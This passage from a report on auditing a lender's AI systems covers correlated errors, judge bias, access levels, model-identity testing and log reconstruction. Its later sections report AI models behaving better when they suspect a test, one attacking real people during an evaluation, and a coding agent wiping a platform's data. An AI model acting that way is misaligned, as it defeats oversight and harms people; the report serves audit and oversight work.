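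After the adjustment for how often models say "Yes", the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of false agreement in text answers, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. A low floor therefore doesn't show that false agreement is rare. Training a model to be consistent removes the contradictions that the check relies on, and may leave the errors in place.

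The lender's auditor could use this check on the language models that read documents. It could ask each model, in separate conversations, whether a payslip shows monthly pay of at least £2,000 and whether it shows less than £2,000. The questions need careful wording, because a pair in which both claims are true would produce a false alarm. The check won't work on the statistical model that makes the final decision, because that model takes in an application and returns only one answer.

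### Judges that favour related models

Similar errors also affect judge models. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the key for grading all the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken.

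Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after accounting for each model's accuracy.

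Shared mistakes are enough to make a judge overrate related models on questions of fact, even if it has no preference for their style. In the test by Kim and colleagues, the judges did not rate any writing. Their answers served as the answer key, and related models gained because they gave the same wrong answers. This is consistent with *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, which found that models have no detectable preference for their own text when quality is equal. Goel and colleagues caution that their results show a correlation and do not establish its cause.

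Hiding the author's identity or rewriting every answer in the same style might help against a preference for style, but not against shared mistakes. To find those, an auditor has to compare the judge's scores with correct answers for each model it judges, as Kim and colleagues recommend. When people read a sample of the lender's refusal letters, the auditor should check how often the judge accepted an explanation that the readers found false.

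### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding more models is an expensive way to get a second opinion. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, and the correct answer to each was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ̄, the formula is:

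effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄)

The average correlation across all items, not only false claims, was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, adding more judges with that correlation could never bring the total above 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model did almost as well as the panel, at 71.8%, and beat it on two other datasets. Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

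The panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and about two votes on a different test with fixed correct answers. So ambiguity alone doesn't seem to explain the shared errors, although sentences like these are often ambiguous and some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Using models from different families again made little difference, with an average correlation of 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

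Kohli also checked whether difficulty explained the correlation. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer scale. This suggests that an auditor can't find the dangerous cases just by asking people which ones look difficult. The result doesn't refute Eckhardt and Lee, whose theory concerns what is hard for the systems themselves.

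Newer models have surpassed the ones in all these studies, so the exact correlations may no longer apply. None of the studies involved loan applications. The auditor therefore has to measure the correlation for its own two systems, on the cases they will handle.

### Estimating the correlation at the lender

The auditor should first choose one kind of claim and one kind of mistake. Wrongly accepting that an applicant earns enough and wrongly denying it are different mistakes, and the two systems may share only one of them. The auditor should estimate wrongful denials separately, using the same method with the claim reversed.

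Next, the auditor needs correct answers that came from neither system. For payslips, two people can read each document separately and a third can settle disagreements. Establishing who would have repaid a loan is harder, because credit bureau files can't show this for applicants whom every lender refuses. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview, whereas almost nobody would have missed out if the firms had chosen at random. If lenders' systems have similar errors, bureau files will have the least information about the people those systems all misjudge.

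The cases should be a random sample of real applications. An auditor who examines only the cases on which the two systems disagree will never see a false agreement. Both systems then process the sample separately, in the versions that the audit will use, and neither receives the other's output. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the sample contains 2,000 applicants who earn too little:

| | Audit AI wrong | Audit AI right | Total |
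|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's system wrong | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Lender's system right | 156 | 1,744 | 1,900 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Here p₁ is 5%, p₂ is 10% and FA is 44 out of 2,000, or 2.2%, so ρ = (0.022 − 0.005) / 0.065, or about 0.26. The audit AI exposes 56 of the system's 100 mistakes.

Because this rests on only 100 mistakes, the true share exposed could plausibly be from 46% to 65%. To get a similar range for ρ, the auditor can draw 2,000 cases at random from the sample, allowing repeats, recalculate ρ, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the range. Kohli used this method with 10,000 repetitions.

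The number of mistakes in the sample matters more than the number of cases. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time, so each made around 65 errors. A system that is wrong on 5% of false claims would need to check about 1,300 false claims to make that many errors. A few hundred cases are enough to reject an obviously unsuitable model before signing a contract, but not to estimate ρ well.

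If one applicant in ten earns too little, the auditor has to label 20,000 applications to find 2,000 who do. If each application takes two minutes to read, an invented figure, reading them all once takes about 670 hours. It is faster to lower the amounts on real payslips, because the auditor then knows the correct answer in advance. However, altered payslips may lack the features that make real ones hard to read, such as irregular hours or several employers. The auditor should therefore compare the result with a smaller sample of unaltered documents.

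For very rare mistakes, even a large sample may contain no joint errors. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software. To be safe, an auditor in this position should assume that the audit AI misses as many of the system's mistakes as its own error rate allows, which may be all of them, instead of setting ρ to zero.

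The auditor should compare candidate models by the share of the system's mistakes they expose, not by ρ alone. A poor model can have a low correlation with the lender's system because it makes so many other mistakes. Sorting the joint errors by type of applicant also helps. If most of the 44 involve seasonal workers, people can review those workers' files, and the audit AI may be good enough for the rest.

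People should also keep checking some of the applications that both systems accept. A random sample shows whether the rate of false agreement has changed. Reviewers can also check applications where the models were least confident. Gorbett and colleagues found that reviewing the least confident 10% of jointly accepted claims turned up errors at more than twice the rate of reviewing a random sample. The auditor should estimate ρ again whenever it or the lender changes a model, because even an update that makes a model more accurate can make its remaining mistakes more like the other model's.

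## Getting access and evidence that the operator cannot shape

To measure how often the lender's system and the audit AI make the same mistakes, the auditor needs real loan applications and the exact version of the system that the lender uses. The lender controls both. If its staff choose the applications and prepare the copy of the system, even a careful auditor can end up testing unrepresentative applications or a version that the lender doesn't use.

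### What each kind of access supports

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an outside evaluator's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access to the model, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probability a language model gives to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen data. White-box access lets the evaluator read and alter all of the model's internal activity and calculate how small changes would affect its output.

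Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, and Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, restate the argument. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator thinks of. Queries have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors and ways around a model's safeguards. With white-box access, an evaluator can use calculation instead of guesswork to search for inputs that make the model fail, and can train the model further to bring out abilities it has but doesn't normally show.

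An auditor who can do little more than query a large language model can still find real faults, but a few thousand queries that turn up none are weak evidence that the model is sound.

It applies less to the lender's decision model, which takes in perhaps 40 numbers (an invented figure). An auditor can use queries to establish whether a change of address changes decisions. But an auditor with only queries has to think of testing postcode, whereas one with access to the internals could see it in the list of the model's inputs.

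Auditors need internal records or interviews to answer some questions. The training data can show that seasonal workers are missing from the lender's past loans. Internal test results can show that the lender knew of a fault or published only its best scores. Interviews can reveal that staff approve exceptions by phone and never write them down. A company's written assurance is much weaker evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, once received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own, but such an attestation is useful only to readers who already trust OpenAI.

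Evaluators also need enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. With longer access, however, the developer may keep changing the model, and the findings may apply to a version that nobody will use.

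### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading AI companies. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The last two columns give the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of queries to several versions, and some company documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
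| 2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, with records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | About $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years of white-box access and monitoring, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large training runs the company did not disclose | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
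| 4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and logs, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of deception | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Only level 1 was achievable when the paper came out. Level 2 depended on better ways to protect companies' secrets and on standard audit methods. The paper described level 3 as at least very difficult and level 4 as infeasible, and its dates for both assumed that large investments would begin soon. It recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The cost figures are loose estimates.

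The largest change comes between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a clean report can't reassure anyone who doubts that assumption.

These levels describe audits of whole companies with many models and data centres. A lender with one decision model could easily give the auditor full white-box access by handing over the model as a file. But the auditor can't tell from the file alone whether it contains the model the lender now uses to decide applications.

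### Checking that the audited system is the one in use

The two can differ for innocent reasons. The lender may prepare a copy in January and update the live system in February. Or the model may stay the same while its instructions, filters or data sources change, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls configuration drift. The paper also warns against auditing a company's best-behaved product while riskier versions run elsewhere.

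The lender's decision model is easy to check, because it always gives the same answer to the same application. The auditor takes past decisions, runs those applications through the audit copy and looks for differences. If the live system decides a share d of applications differently, the probability that a random sample of n shows no difference is:

P(no difference found) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If the two systems disagree on d = 0.1% of applications, the chance that n = 3,000 decisions all match is about 5%. So if they do all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the systems disagree on fewer than one application in a thousand.

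The calculation holds only if every decision had the same chance of selection, so the auditor must draw the sample. If the lender's staff choose the 3,000 files, the calculation no longer applies, even if they are honest. They might leave out broker applications because another office stores them, and that office may run an older version of the model. The auditor should get the full list of application numbers, pick from it at random, and only then ask for the files. It should also check the length of the list against an outside source, such as a credit bureau's count of the lender's enquiries. All of this assumes that the decision records are complete and unaltered.

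A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a single mismatch proves nothing. The auditor has to compare the overall pattern of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, give a method for this. The tester sends the same prompts several times to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under test. The similarity of two answers to one prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token, which is a word or part of one. The test then calculates:

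distance = (average similarity within the copy's answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large it could get by chance, the tester mixes the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. An original distance larger than 95% of these random results is evidence that the two systems differ.

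With 20 to 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave a different pattern of answers from Meta's published weights, and some differed as much as a different model would. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, and all of its services passed. He disclosed the connection, and the researchers did not share the results with any provider before publication.

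Later work is less encouraging about detecting small differences. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that on smaller models the same kind of test detected a compressed version less than a fifth of the time. Honest variation also makes testing harder, because providers choose their own settings for randomness, penalties for repeated words and default instructions, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, set equality tests to tolerate this variation and then replaced one answer in ten with an answer from another model. The tests never detected the replacement with 200 requests.

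TokenRhythm's own method uses the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer is. It first adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. When another model supplied one in ten answers, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials, using 200 requests. False alarms stayed below 7% at each of 26 honest services. In one trial, where the substitute was the previous release from the same model family, the method never detected the replacement. It also requires the claimed model's weights, which an outside auditor of a commercial model seldom has.

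*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied equality testing to resellers of commercial models, cautions that a pass applies only to the samples tested and doesn't certify that a service is faithful. Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to each word give stronger evidence than the text, but four of the eleven providers they listed in March 2025 did not supply them. They also discuss special hardware that can prove which model ran, though the operator has to install it.

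At the lender, a language model reads payslips, and the live system stores one reading of each. To test whether the audit copy matches the live system, the auditor can run the copy nine times on each of 500 payslips, with the same instructions, and find which of the ten readings, including the stored one, differs most from the others. If the two systems are the same, the stored reading will differ most about 50 times, or one time in ten. A count of 80 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. (All figures are invented.) The lender may have a good explanation, such as an update, but findings about the copy would no longer apply to the live system.

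### Facebook's news feed during the 2020 election

An outside study can run into this problem even with strong protections. In 2020, academics worked with Meta on experiments about Facebook, Instagram and the US election. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote. Meta funded the research but did not pay the outside academics, as it stressed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

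An experiment by Guess and colleagues ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Some users got a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual feed, ranked by an algorithm. The algorithmic feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content. But during the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to that feed to limit misinformation about the election.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used another Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around this time. They concluded that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds, so the result may not hold for Facebook's normal algorithm. They acknowledged that the two analyses define untrustworthy content differently and that the periods don't match exactly.

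Meta replied that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions and pointed out that they had compared the new feed with Facebook's algorithm at the time. The editor-in-chief of *Science*, which published the study, thought no correction was warranted, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

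Nothing in the dispute suggests that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and it had an obvious other reason to make them. Even so, researchers need to know which algorithm the users saw, and the exact dates and effects of most of the changes are still not public. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Meta withdrew some in late November or early December, so the comparison feed probably changed more than once during the experiment.

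The lender's auditor can guard against this by requiring a dated log of every change to the model, its settings and the script that prepares its inputs. If the log shows an update in March, the auditor should analyse the decisions before and after it separately, and the report should name the versions it covers. The auditor should also repeat the comparison each month with fresh production decisions, which would reveal a change that nobody logged.

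### When a model behaves differently under examination

An auditor can have the right language model and still get unrepresentative results, because the model responds to everything in its input, including clues about who is asking and why. The lender's decision model doesn't have this problem, since it returns the same answer whoever sends the application.

*User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues from the research organisation Transluce, tested Claude models with 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities and ordinary Americans. The tasks had nothing to do with the user's identity, such as grading an answer or stating how confident the model was that it would act as it had just said it would. With famous AI figures, that confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average than with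 ordinary users, and grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10.

Those averages are small, but some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points and the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Her identity also lowered stated confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families. A judge model found that the reasoning explicitly mentioned the user in only 0.84% of the main trials, so an auditor who reads the reasoning will usually see no sign of the effect. Reviewing an AI agent's actions and reasoning is a common way to monitor it, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

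Zhong and colleagues do not consider the shifts obviously harmful in the situations they tested, but they warn that tests with invented names and companies may miss behaviour that depends on real ones. Auditors also have reason to check what information the model receives about them. The programming tool Claude Code, for instance, gives the model the email address of the user's Anthropic account, and an address at a well-known safety organisation could change the results.

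A model can also recognise that it is being tested. In Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators with white-box access found signs inside the model, in 43% of transcripts, that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. The figure for three other recent Claude models was 32% to 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about which way the choices changed, or by how much. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look safer than it is.

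A small experiment shows how an auditor might find out whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Such runs are expensive, so peralice tried only one added line, but an auditor can repeat the comparison on the cases that matter most.

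Bad behaviour in a test is still evidence about a model that had concluded nothing was real, though good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault.

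The lender's auditor can make its tests realistic by submitting its altered payslips through the normal application process. It can then compare the results with those for real, unaltered payslips to see whether the model behaves differently during tests. Suppose the model misreads 2% of the test payslips and 5% of the real ones (both figures are invented). The auditor would first check whether the real payslips were harder to read. If they were not, something about the tests is changing the model's behaviour, and the auditor should report the 5% rate from production.

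Production samples avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they contain only what has already happened. They can't show how the system will handle a type of forged payslip that nobody has used yet, or customers of a loan the lender will launch next month. A system not yet in use has no production samples. An auditor therefore also needs invented cases, even though they will be less realistic.

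### What access costs the operator

Operators have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from its word probabilities, and that a leaked list of weaknesses in its safeguards would help attackers. An auditor with several clients may unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another. Privacy law restricts access to some data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information. The lender would have to expose the incomes and debts of people who never agreed to an audit. If its scoring rules leaked, applicants could tailor their forms to fit those rules.

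Access also takes staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visits. The people who know the system best are usually busy running it. A long evaluation can also delay a product. Standard terms shorten negotiations, and a single contact can handle most of the auditor's requests.

Established methods can reduce the risk of leaks. The operator can let auditors examine a model's internals through a controlled connection, so the model never leaves the operator's servers. The operator can also issue accounts that expire automatically, show each person only what their task requires, and record what they open. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see a rival's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would give their own side an advantage.

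Some of these measures put the audit back on the operator's servers, where its staff may be able to watch. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure environments that protect the operator's information and prevent the operator from observing or influencing the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this with the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems not in production use. For a lender, a simpler solution is to have a third company host the data and the audit AI under contract to both sides.

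*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when an operator refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors do, and that there be a fair process for settling disagreements. A lender that won't reveal its model's internals may be protecting a real trade secret, and the auditor can still send queries and report a narrower conclusion. Privacy is a much weaker reason for refusing to let the auditor draw its own sample of files, because files chosen by the lender would contain the same kinds of personal data.

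## Reconstructing a single decision

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant in March and she complains in June. The auditor has access to the lender's records and models, and has to establish how the refusal came about. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that trade in financial markets, proposes a test of whether this is possible. A reviewer who has only the records should be able to tell what the system took in and looked up, which tools it called, what it produced and whether a person intervened. The researchers looked for five things in each study: timed inputs, the agent's reasoning, the intention behind each order, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. No study recorded enough to pass the test, and the best recorded three of the five.

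### The question and the records

"Why did you refuse me?" contains several questions, and each needs different evidence. The auditor needs the applicant's original documents to check whether the system had its facts right, and a working copy of the model to test whether a different fact would have changed the result. The reason for a rule may be in old emails. The auditor should write the question down before opening the files, or it may answer whichever question the logs happen to cover.

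In this invented case, the auditor checks whether the system read the applicant's documents correctly and, if not, whether a correct reading would have led to approval. The applicant has two part-time jobs, and her payslips show £1,450 and £900 a month.

| Record | Contents in this case |
|---|---|
| Original documents | Two payslips, £2,350 a month in total |
| Output of the language model that reads payslips | Monthly income £1,450 |
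| Model versions and settings | The supplier's version number for the payslip reader; the decision model's file |
| Instructions to the language model | A request for "the applicant's monthly pay" |
| Retrieved documents | Her credit bureau file as it stood in March |
| Tool calls | None, because the lender's system uses no tools |
| Score and rule | 0.74; the lender approves at 0.80 or above |
| Human action | Nobody reviewed the refusal |

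The auditor needs the March copy of the credit file, because a new request in June could return different information. If the system were an agent that used tools, the auditor would also need every tool call and its result, in order.

How the operator files these records can determine whether they are useful. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), researchers gave a language model the records of 44 runs by agents that develop trading strategies, and asked it to find specific evidence. When the files were ordered by stage and linked to each other, the model found all the evidence and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. When the same files were in no order, the model found 43.2% of the evidence and the researchers could not replay any of the decisions. The lender can avoid much of this problem by putting the same application number on every record of a decision.

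### When the logs do not contain the answer

In February 2026, a session of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran a command that wiped the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, including two and a half years of student submissions. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that the destruction is well documented, but no single record shows what policy authorised it. Solozobov uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that if logs exist, an auditor can use them to answer their question.

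The model breaks a decision into eight properties: who acted, on whose authority, where the decision began and ended, which policy applied, what the decision was based on, which data it involved, when in the system's life it happened and how strongly someone verified it. For each property, the auditor determines whether the records supply all, part or none of the information, or contradict each other. A further category, "opaque", is for a language model's internal reasoning, which the method replaces with a description of the inputs, the rules in force and the outputs the system could have produced.

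Operators fall into five levels. At level 1, staff assemble evidence by hand after a complaint, which takes days or weeks. At level 2, they still work by hand but follow documented procedures. At level 3, systems capture the required properties automatically. At level 4, the operator has also tested which of a set of questions it can answer from its records, and at level 5 it monitors this continuously. An operator can be at different levels for different properties, and its overall level is its lowest level on any property needed to answer the questions.

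The method also gives a completeness score, which averages 1 for each property the records supply fully, normally 0.5 for each partial one and 0 for each missing one. The score is generous because opaque reasoning counts as 1. On 140 synthetic decisions, average scores ranged from 53.6%, for teams of agents whose work crossed between software platforms, to 100%, for a conventional system with a fixed decision point. Solozobov presents these results as a feasibility exercise, so they are not evidence about real companies' records.

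An average score can hide an important gap. The scoring software merges two of the properties, leaving seven. If the lender's records fully supply five, partly supply one and omit the policy in force in March, the score is 5.5/7, or 79%, but nobody can tell the applicant which rule the lender applied. This gap is common in agents' logs. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), a small pilot, compared six trace formats and found that the policy behind a decision could be recovered from Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith and OpenAI traces, but not from those of Anthropic, Google's Vertex or MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools. The lender can look for such gaps before anyone complains by trying to explain ten old refusals.

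### Checking that the log is whole

The lender's staff could edit an ordinary log without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes this harder. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same code. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes a log that builds its chain in these steps:

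1. The software writes an entry for the decision in a fixed format, so that the same contents always produce the same text.
2. It puts the previous entry's hash in front of that text.
3. It calculates a hash of the two together and stores it with the entry.
4. For the next decision, it starts from the hash it has just stored.

If eᵢ is the text of entry i, ‖ means joining two texts and SHA-256 is the standard function that calculates the hash, then:

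hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

To check the chain, the auditor recalculates every hash from the beginning. Suppose the refusal is entry 210,000 and someone changes the income recorded there in May. The recalculated hash will not match the stored one. If that person also replaces the stored hash, entry 210,001 will fail the check, because its hash depends on the old one.

However, the lender owns the log and can also recalculate all the later hashes. An ordinary computer would do this for a few hundred thousand entries in less than a minute, and the new chain would pass the check.

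A chain that has lost its newest entries also passes verification, because the remaining links are intact. Shaw demonstrated this with a database that confirmed each record before saving it to disk. In five runs, crashes destroyed the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still passed.

The remedy is for the lender to send the latest hash and the number of entries each night to an outside witness it doesn't control, such as the auditor. The witness learns nothing about the applicants. If the lender later rewrites or shortens the part of the log that existed that night, it can no longer produce a chain that matches the witness's copy. Entries since the last message remain unprotected, so hourly messages are better than nightly ones. The lender could also print the entry number and hash on every refusal letter, so that each refused applicant has a copy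 to check against the log.

Even then, the software may have left decisions out of the log or written false entries, so the auditor has to compare the log with outside records, such as the credit bureau's count of enquiries. Shaw's experiment used the same principle, since the test client kept its own list of every request.

Shaw's main design saves the record before returning a decision and returns nothing if it can't save. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, with 13 kinds of fault such as crashes and full disks, no decision that reached a client was missing from the log. Saving first limited one customer to about 58 decisions a second on a laptop, far more than a lender that makes one about every 32 seconds would need. But 287 recorded decisions never reached the client and 4,548 arrived after the client's deadline, so a log entry shows that the system reached a decision, but not that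 anyone carried it out.

### Replaying the decision

The auditor then reruns the decision from its stored inputs. The lender's decision model always gives the same score for the same numbers, so it should return 0.74. Any other result means the auditor has the wrong version, inputs or settings.

The language model that read the payslips may give a different answer when rerun. It assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks among them at random, which is called sampling. The supplier may also have updated the model without notice, as Ren and colleagues warn.

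Small rounding differences can also change a model's answer. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests a server is processing together. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word.

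An agent's decision is also harder to reconstruct because a website or database it consulted may have changed. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, deals with this by recording everything that passes between an agent and the outside world, then replaying the run with the network cut off. All 250 test replays matched the originals. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that likewise reuses the model's recorded answers during replay instead of calling the model again.

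This kind of replay shows that the surrounding software turns the same answers into the same result. The model doesn't run, so the replay can't show whether it would give those answers again. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends stating exactly which conditions a replay repeated and which records it compared. Comparing only final answers would miss cases where an agent reached the same decision after looking up different information.

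The auditor can separate the possible causes of a mismatch in stages:

1. Supply the recorded income of £1,450 to the decision model. If the score is not 0.74, something other than the language model has changed, or a record is missing.
2. Run the language model many times on the same payslips, with the original instructions and settings. If it often returns £1,450, sampling is enough to explain the reading.
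3. Turn sampling off and repeat. Any remaining variation comes from numerical differences or from a change at the supplier between runs. If the auditor has the model on its own machine and sends one request at a time, the numerical differences should disappear.
4. Run a fixed set of control payslips and compare the answers with those from March. A clear shift means that the model or its settings have changed.

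The last stage works only if the lender ran the control payslips in March, so the lender should run the same few dozen invented payslips every day and log the answers.

Suppose the control answers have not shifted, and the language model reads the applicant's income as £1,450 in 21 of 60 runs and as £2,350 in the other 39. The refusal then depended partly on chance. If £1,450 had never appeared, the auditor could conclude that the model probably produces it in fewer than 5% of runs, since an answer with a 5% chance of appearing in each run would be absent from all 60 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). That would not prove that the model had changed. An error that affects 1% of applications would still affect 10,000 people a year at this lender, and those are the people most likely to complain.

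A model that makes the same decision every time may still be wrong. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that ran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three financial tasks. Small models almost always repeated their decisions but were right only 20% to 42% of the time, while frontier models repeated theirs 50% to 96% of the time. Even if a replay reproduces the decision, the auditor therefore has to compare the model's reading of the payslips with the payslips themselves.

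An auditor may still be able to reconstruct a decision after a failed replay. According to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), a result can be traced without the model repeating itself exactly, but this requires records that connect the inputs, outside interactions and checks to the result the operator accepted.

### Changing one input at a time

Once the replay works, the auditor can find out what the refusal depended on by changing the inputs and running the decision model again. These scores are invented:

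| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | Refuse |
| Income from £1,450 to £2,350 | 0.83 | Approve |
| Time in current job from 7 months to 3 years | 0.75 | Refuse |
| Postcode to a neighbouring district | 0.77 | Refuse |
| Time at address from 8 months to 2 years | 0.76 | Refuse |
| Postcode and time at address together | 0.81 | Approve |

Correcting the income turns the refusal into an approval, which answers the auditor's question. The postcode and the time at her address also affect the outcome, but only when both change. An auditor who changed one input at a time would have concluded that neither could affect it. A model with 40 inputs has 780 pairs of inputs, and a program can quickly test one change to each pair.

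Some combinations describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years in the same job, and the model's score for such a person means little. Changes to the payslips also have to go through the language model, so the auditor must run each version many times and compare how often the language model produces each reading.

### Why the system's own explanation is weak evidence

Suppose a language model drafted the refusal letter and gave the applicant's short time in her job as the reason. That model had seen her application and the result, but not the decision model's calculation, so its reason was a plausible guess. The tests show that three years in the job would have raised her score by only 0.01.

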